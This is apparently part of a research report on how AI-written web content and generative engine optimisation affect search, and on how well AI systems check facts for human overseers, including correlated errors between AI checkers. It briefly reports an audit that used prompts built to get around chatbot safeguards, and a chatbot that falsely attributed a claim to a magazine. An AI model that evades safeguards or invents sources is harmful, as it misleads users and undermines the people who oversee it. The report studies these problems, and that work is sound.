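Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested this in a simulation. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then had a small language model write 20 more articles for each question by recombining the original pages, as a content farm might. They added these one at a time until AI had written two thirds of the pool. The keyword ranker BM25 chose the top ten pages, and a language model answered the question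 from them.

They ran the same simulation with sabotaged articles, in which a model had replaced facts with plausible errors. The table gives the results for the keyword ranker.

| AI share of the pool | AI share of top ten (recombined articles) | Answer accuracy | AI share of top ten (sabotaged articles) | Answer accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 14% | 67.9% |
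| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 24% | 66.8% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 19% | 65.6% |

The recombined articles' share of the results grew faster than their share of the pool, but accuracy hardly changed. That stability offers limited reassurance, because the model built the articles from the original ten pages and added no new evidence. An overseer who opened the top ten results at the end would find about eight AI-written articles, which could agree simply because they shared sources. Yu and colleagues didn't track individual errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often an error on one page spread to several others.

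The sabotaged articles lowered accuracy by less than three points, mainly because the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them. Someone reading the results page wouldn't have that protection. However, 38% of the sabotaged articles still gave the correct answer, so the 19% exposure overstates how many results were wrong. When a language model ranked the pages instead, it kept nearly all the sabotaged articles out of the top ten, but the recombined ones still reached 80%.

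The simulation involved no people, and all its models, including the one that judged correctness, came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so they may make or miss the same errors. The simulation shows that stable accuracy can hide a loss of independent sources, but not how far this has happened on the real web.

### What AI search engines cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and checked the sources they cited. About 16% of the 19,154 sources the researchers could analyse were AI-written. Copilot had the highest share (27.8%), followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The researchers didn't test whether these pages were accurate, so many may be harmless.

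Overseers would have had trouble recognising the AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that AI had helped write them and found none. Some 28 of the AI-written sources came from a single site, factually.co, whose homepage calls it an "AI-powered research tool". Because of the site's name, an overseer could easily mistake a model's text for a human fact-check.

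Some publishers also write pages so that AI search engines will cite them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, trained a detector for this practice and ran it on 10,095 pages from Google and Gemini searches. It flagged 8.9% of the pages, and 16.4% of those with a stated last-modified date in 2026. About 69% of the citations on flagged pages led to sources that are hard to verify, such as sites where users post their own content. Chu and colleagues warn that an operator can publish a false claim on one site and cite it from another. An overseer who only checks the citation would accept the false claim, because the link works and the cited page supports it.

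Part of the apparent rise in optimised pages may come from the growth in AI writing. The detector wrongly flagged unoptimised test pages about 11 percentage points more often when they were written by AI than when they were written by humans. Chu and colleagues also call their results estimates, since nobody knows which live pages publishers have optimised.

They took their pages from search results released with *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which compared ordinary Google results, Gemini and Google's AI overviews on 11,500 queries. For a typical query, any two of the three shared only 11% to 18% of their combined sources. Even with so little overlap in addresses, an AI overview and the ordinary results may not give an overseer two independent checks, because different pages can repeat the same text.

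The AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to use popular, government or educational sites. For queries about politicians, 15.0% of the rated sources Gemini used had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI overviews and 10.6% for ordinary results. In one case, an AI overview named the winner of a boxing match that hadn't yet taken place. It listed several sources, but only one, a post by a satirical sports account, contained this claim, so counting the citations would have misled an overseer.

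*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and Iqbal, 2026) examined 55,393 trending queries and found that the sites cited in AI overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. Grossman and colleagues' results were less favourable to the overviews, possibly because their credibility ratings covered only queries about politicians. But Xu and Iqbal also found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of the claims in the overviews, and that this had little to do with how credible the pages were.

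### Do search systems favour AI-written text?

If search engines ranked AI text above human text of equal quality, the loop would strengthen itself. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search models on 14 collections of human-written passages and AI-written versions with the same meaning. The five models trained on examples of which passages answer which queries favoured the AI versions in every collection, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Results for the other eight were mixed.

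The training seems to cause the preference. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the other models the same kind of training, all three shifted towards AI text. They explain this by saying that passages marked as relevant tend to be fluent and predictable, as AI text is, so the models learn to score that style higher. But predictability barely correlated with the ranking scores (about 0.02 to 0.03), so it can't be the whole explanation.

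Other studies found no such preference. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword rankers favour human-written documents when people write the queries. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports no such bias in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The keyword ranker's results in Yu and colleagues' simulation did fill up with AI articles, but the model that wrote them was told to include distinctive keywords from the original pages. The ranker may have rewarded those keywords rather than AI authorship.

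Within Bing's top 20 results, He and Govindan found that mostly AI-written sites ranked almost the same as other sites, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11. Laboratory tests of single ranking models can't show how commercial search engines treat AI text, because those engines combine many signals.

### Which remedies break the loop?

An overseer can look for a copy of the page that the Internet Archive saved before the chatbot gave its answer, because text in that copy can't have come from the answer. A copy from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is even better, because very few pages contained AI text then.

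A page's date must come from the archive, because only about 20% of the pages that Chu and colleagues collected carried a usable modification date, and He and Govindan note that publishers may enter false ones. An old web address doesn't show that the current content is old either. Of the mostly AI-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 68% had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. One of them, CGS.org, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. An overseer who reads laterally by looking up the site's old owner could end up trusting the new posts.

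An archive search protects against copies of AI output, but old pages still contain the human errors that models learned. A page from 2015 could easily repeat the mistaken story about elephants and mirrors. An archive search also can't confirm anything that happened after the chosen date.

Provenance records, which show where a page's content came from, could expose copying more directly. Yu and colleagues propose that search engines use them to flag fluent pages with few sources before indexing them. They didn't test the idea, and it would need information that many publishers don't give. Of the 898 pages that Chu and colleagues flagged as optimised, 409 had no traceable citations.

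Many claims can be checked more safely against the document or database where the fact originates, such as the text of a law, a court register or a table from a statistics office. A complete list of Shannon's publications would have shown that the paper was invented, no matter how many web pages described it. The overseer has to open the record itself, because a trustworthy web address doesn't guarantee a primary source. Allaham and Diakopoulos found AI-written pages even on government domains, many of them in PubMed Central, a US government archive that hosts papers by outside researchers. But many claims have no such record, and a layperson may not be able to interpret one that exists.

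## Are AI systems that search the web better checkers?

An AI system can read dozens of web pages in the time a rater needs for one, and such systems now do many web checks. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI that searched the web was right on 87.7% of sentences, more often than the people who searched. Other comparisons also favour the AI, but several test an easier task than checking an AI answer. The main worry is that a checker may share the errors of the model it checks, which would make the check circular.

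### How an AI checker works

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and it replies that there is normally a fee and that the number is 119. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses this answer as an example. Like the fact-checker in the Google DeepMind study, an AI checker would split the answer into two claims, one about the fee and one about the number. For each claim, it would write a query using words likely to appear in official pages or news reports, choose a passage from the results, and give a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. A page that says ambulances are free refutes the claim about the fee.

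Niwa and colleagues tested where six models go wrong by giving them 1,738 claims from chatbot answers about misleading stories on Japanese social media. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and weight the three verdicts equally.

| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Four smaller models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No evidence | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.42–0.49 |
| The deciding passage | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.75 |
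| A long extract from the page | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.52–0.62 |

Evidence helped every model, but it helped less when the model had to find the right passage among ten extracts. A real search would be harder still, because these extracts always included the passage that human annotators had relied on, and every page came from a list of approved sites.

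All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details, although for three of them the gap could be due to chance. Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the details. An overseer who sees that a checker confirmed nine of ten claims should therefore look at which one it didn't confirm.

Seeing the whole answer also misled the smaller models. One of them labelled 54% of claims "supported" when it saw only the claim and the deciding passage, but 93% when it also saw the question and the full answer, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5.

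### Do chatbots beat a page of search results?

The most direct comparison is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which the American broadcaster NPR worked on with NewsGuard and published in August 2026. Researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

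The chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

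This scoring was generous to the search engines, since one sound link was enough to pass, even if most people would never have opened it. But the test compared chatbots with pages of results, not with people using search engines. A careful person could open the best link or try a second query. And because all 15 stories were false, a chatbot that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, so the test can't measure how well chatbots tell true stories from false ones.

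Google objected that such questions are "rare" and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. An answer from Meta AI shows why NPR didn't count such answers as debunks. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation. An overseer who reads the first lines and sees the name of a respected magazine would probably accept the claim.

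### Why did NewsGuard's 2025 audit look so much worse?

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. NewsGuard blamed the increase on web search, saying that chatbots that had once declined to answer now drew on unreliable pages. The share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero.

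If every response was a false claim, a debunk or a non-answer, these figures also imply that the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%, so their accuracy fell, but their error rate did not nearly double. Part of the overall increase in false responses came from answering questions that the chatbots used to avoid, and a checker is sometimes right to say that it can't tell.

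NewsGuard's monthly results also vary widely. The combined rate of false claims and non-answers was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. In the July test, chatbots debunked 75% of the claims (*July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025), about the same as in NPR's test a year later. The two projects therefore don't show that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026.

NewsGuard's and NPR's tests also differed in method. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard used neutral and leading questions, as NPR did, but also malicious prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Inflection (57%) and Perplexity (47%) gave false answers most often, and NPR tested neither.

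The age of the claims probably mattered too. NewsGuard's June 2025 audit used claims that had spread that month, when reliable reports were scarce or late (NewsGuard, 2025), whereas some of NPR's stories were seven months old. But chatbots can still get a claim wrong after a correction is available. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about them.

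### How reliable are the sources that chatbots cite?

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues put 100 debunked claims to four assistants. They wrote some prompts in the voice of a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim and others in the voice of a believer who wanted to confirm it. They then looked up credibility ratings for the cited sites and excluded unrated sites.

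| Assistant | Sources per chat | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Only about one in fifty of GPT-5's rated sources was non-credible, but it cited so many sources that about one chat in seven included a disinformation site. Citing more pages doesn't necessarily give the overseer better evidence. GPT-5 chose better sources in its "thinking" mode, where 0.4% were non-credible, compared with 2.2% otherwise.

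Posing as a believer made little difference to the share of non-credible sources. It rose from 1.8% to 2.7% for GPT-4o, which could be due to chance, and changed even less for the other assistants. This is reassuring for an overseer who words a question badly, though posing as a believer may still have affected what the assistants wrote.

Good sources don't guarantee a good answer, either. Perplexity had the best sources in Vykopal and colleagues' study but one of the highest rates of false answers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. The choice of claims may explain the difference. Vykopal and colleagues took theirs from published fact-checks, and 63% to 90% of the chats cited at least one fact-checking site. Fact-checks of a chatbot's own mistakes are much rarer.

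According to Liu and colleagues, whose own study is discussed next, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that even with web search and step-by-step reasoning, language models struggled to verify political claims unless researchers supplied selected background material.

### Checkers do worse when the right answer is "no"

*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on 12,165 yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a Chinese search engine. The systems were three search engines, three AI overviews and three language models without web access. For the search engines, Liu and colleagues simulated a "lazy" user who takes the first result with a definite answer.

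When the systems gave a definite answer, they were right 73% to 79% of the time, and no type was clearly best. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the right answer was "yes" for 69% of the questions. The systems did much worse on the rest:

| System | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search engines (lazy user) | Over 88% | 32–45% |
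| AI overviews | Over 82% | Under 60% |
| Language models without search | Over 77% | Under 65% |

The lazy user would wrongly conclude "yes" for more than half of the questions whose answer was "no". A "diligent" user who followed the majority of the first three definite results did hardly any better on these questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages directly support a claim more often than they contradict it. If so, an overseer who reads three pages instead of one will often just find more support for an error.

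AI overviews seemed to handle these questions better than search engines, but they gave no definite answer about a fifth of the time. If we count those cases as failures, overviews were right on 56% to 61% of all questions and search engines on 62% to 72%. Which is the better checker depends on whether the overseer can look further when the system gives no definite answer.

A language model created the reference answers from one or more passages per question, and that model was also one of the nine systems. Human checks of samples supported the labels overall, but agreement was lower for search results. Small differences between systems therefore mean little.

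### AI checkers compared with people

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Community Notes, a feature on X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), an AI system searched the web and X to write 1,614 notes over three months. More than 42,000 users rated these notes or the 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

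Politically neutral users rated the helpfulness of human notes at about 0.79 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher. Among right-leaning users, the AI's advantage was only about 0.01. Users also tended to say that the AI's notes cited better sources. But a helpful rating doesn't show that a note is accurate, and the AI wrote a note only when it judged that it had enough evidence, while a rater's queue also contains claims without enough evidence.

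*Mind2Web 2* (2025) compares an AI judge with a person more directly. The judge checked long answers from AI search systems, including whether the cited pages supported them. A human evaluator repeated 720 of its checks and disagreed with 35. When an experienced developer of the judge reviewed these with the evaluator, 27 turned out to be the evaluator's errors and seven the judge's. In the remaining case, two sources gave different years.

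This suggests an error rate of about 1% for the AI and 4% for the person. But the AI had the help of a detailed marking scheme that people had refined for each task, with 50 items on average. It also mostly had to read pages that the answer cited rather than find its own. The team re-examined only the disagreements, so any mistake that the AI and the person both made would have counted as correct.

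### How often do different models make the same mistake?

The same gap appears when one AI checks another. If both accept a false claim, nothing alerts the overseer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens from each checker's error rate and the correlation between their errors. If two checkers each accept a share *p* of false claims, the second will repeat this share of the first one's errors:

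*p* + *ρ* × (1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. In the table, each checker accepts 10% of false claims. The correlations come from real measurements, but the error rate is invented.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | First checker's errors that the second catches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 0 | 90% |
| Different model families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 67% |
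| Same model family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 58% |
| Leading models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 40% |

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard formula, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may come from wrong reference answers, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on those.

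Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing a checker from a different company. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to detect whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them, but the share of false claims that both treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as whether their families differed, so an accurate second checker can be a better choice than one that only comes from a different family.

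When models fail on the same question, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

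People's errors may be more varied than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A person who disagrees with several chatbots may therefore be worth listening to even when the chatbots are more accurate on average.

These studies mostly tested models without web search, so they don't show how often checkers that search the web share errors. A good page could correct a mistake that two models had both learned. But if both models retrieve the same bad page, or copies of it in search results full of AI text, searching could give them a new shared error.

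### Do models favour answers from their own family?

A checker might also be too lenient with answers from a model in its own family. This bias is hard to measure because a checker may prefer its own family's answers simply for being better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in reviewing earlier work.

The results are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency in 7,489 decisions about child safety, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. The leniency was too small to change the models' ranking much. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of three model families. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority, made a judge less accurate, and an auditor from the same family recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The best auditor from another family depended on the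 type of cue, so an organisation would have to test the judge and auditor it plans to use together.

### Does AI help weaken people's own checking?

Someone still has to notice when the AI checker is wrong, and using it regularly might make people worse at this. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and judged new items alone.

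Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone right afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

This decline doesn't clearly show that people lost skill. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. People may have done worse after the conversations because they were tired or had relaxed after getting help, and then recovered by the next session. No group did the same tasks without AI, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. There is firmer evidence that a month of correct, well-explained verdicts didn't make people detectably better at judging news for themselves.

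Before the experiment, the researchers had also removed the six of the original 55 items that their AI misjudged. Participants who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and in this experiment they were right to do so. The experiment did not test how many would have given up a right answer for a wrong one if the chatbot had argued for the wrong one just as persuasively.
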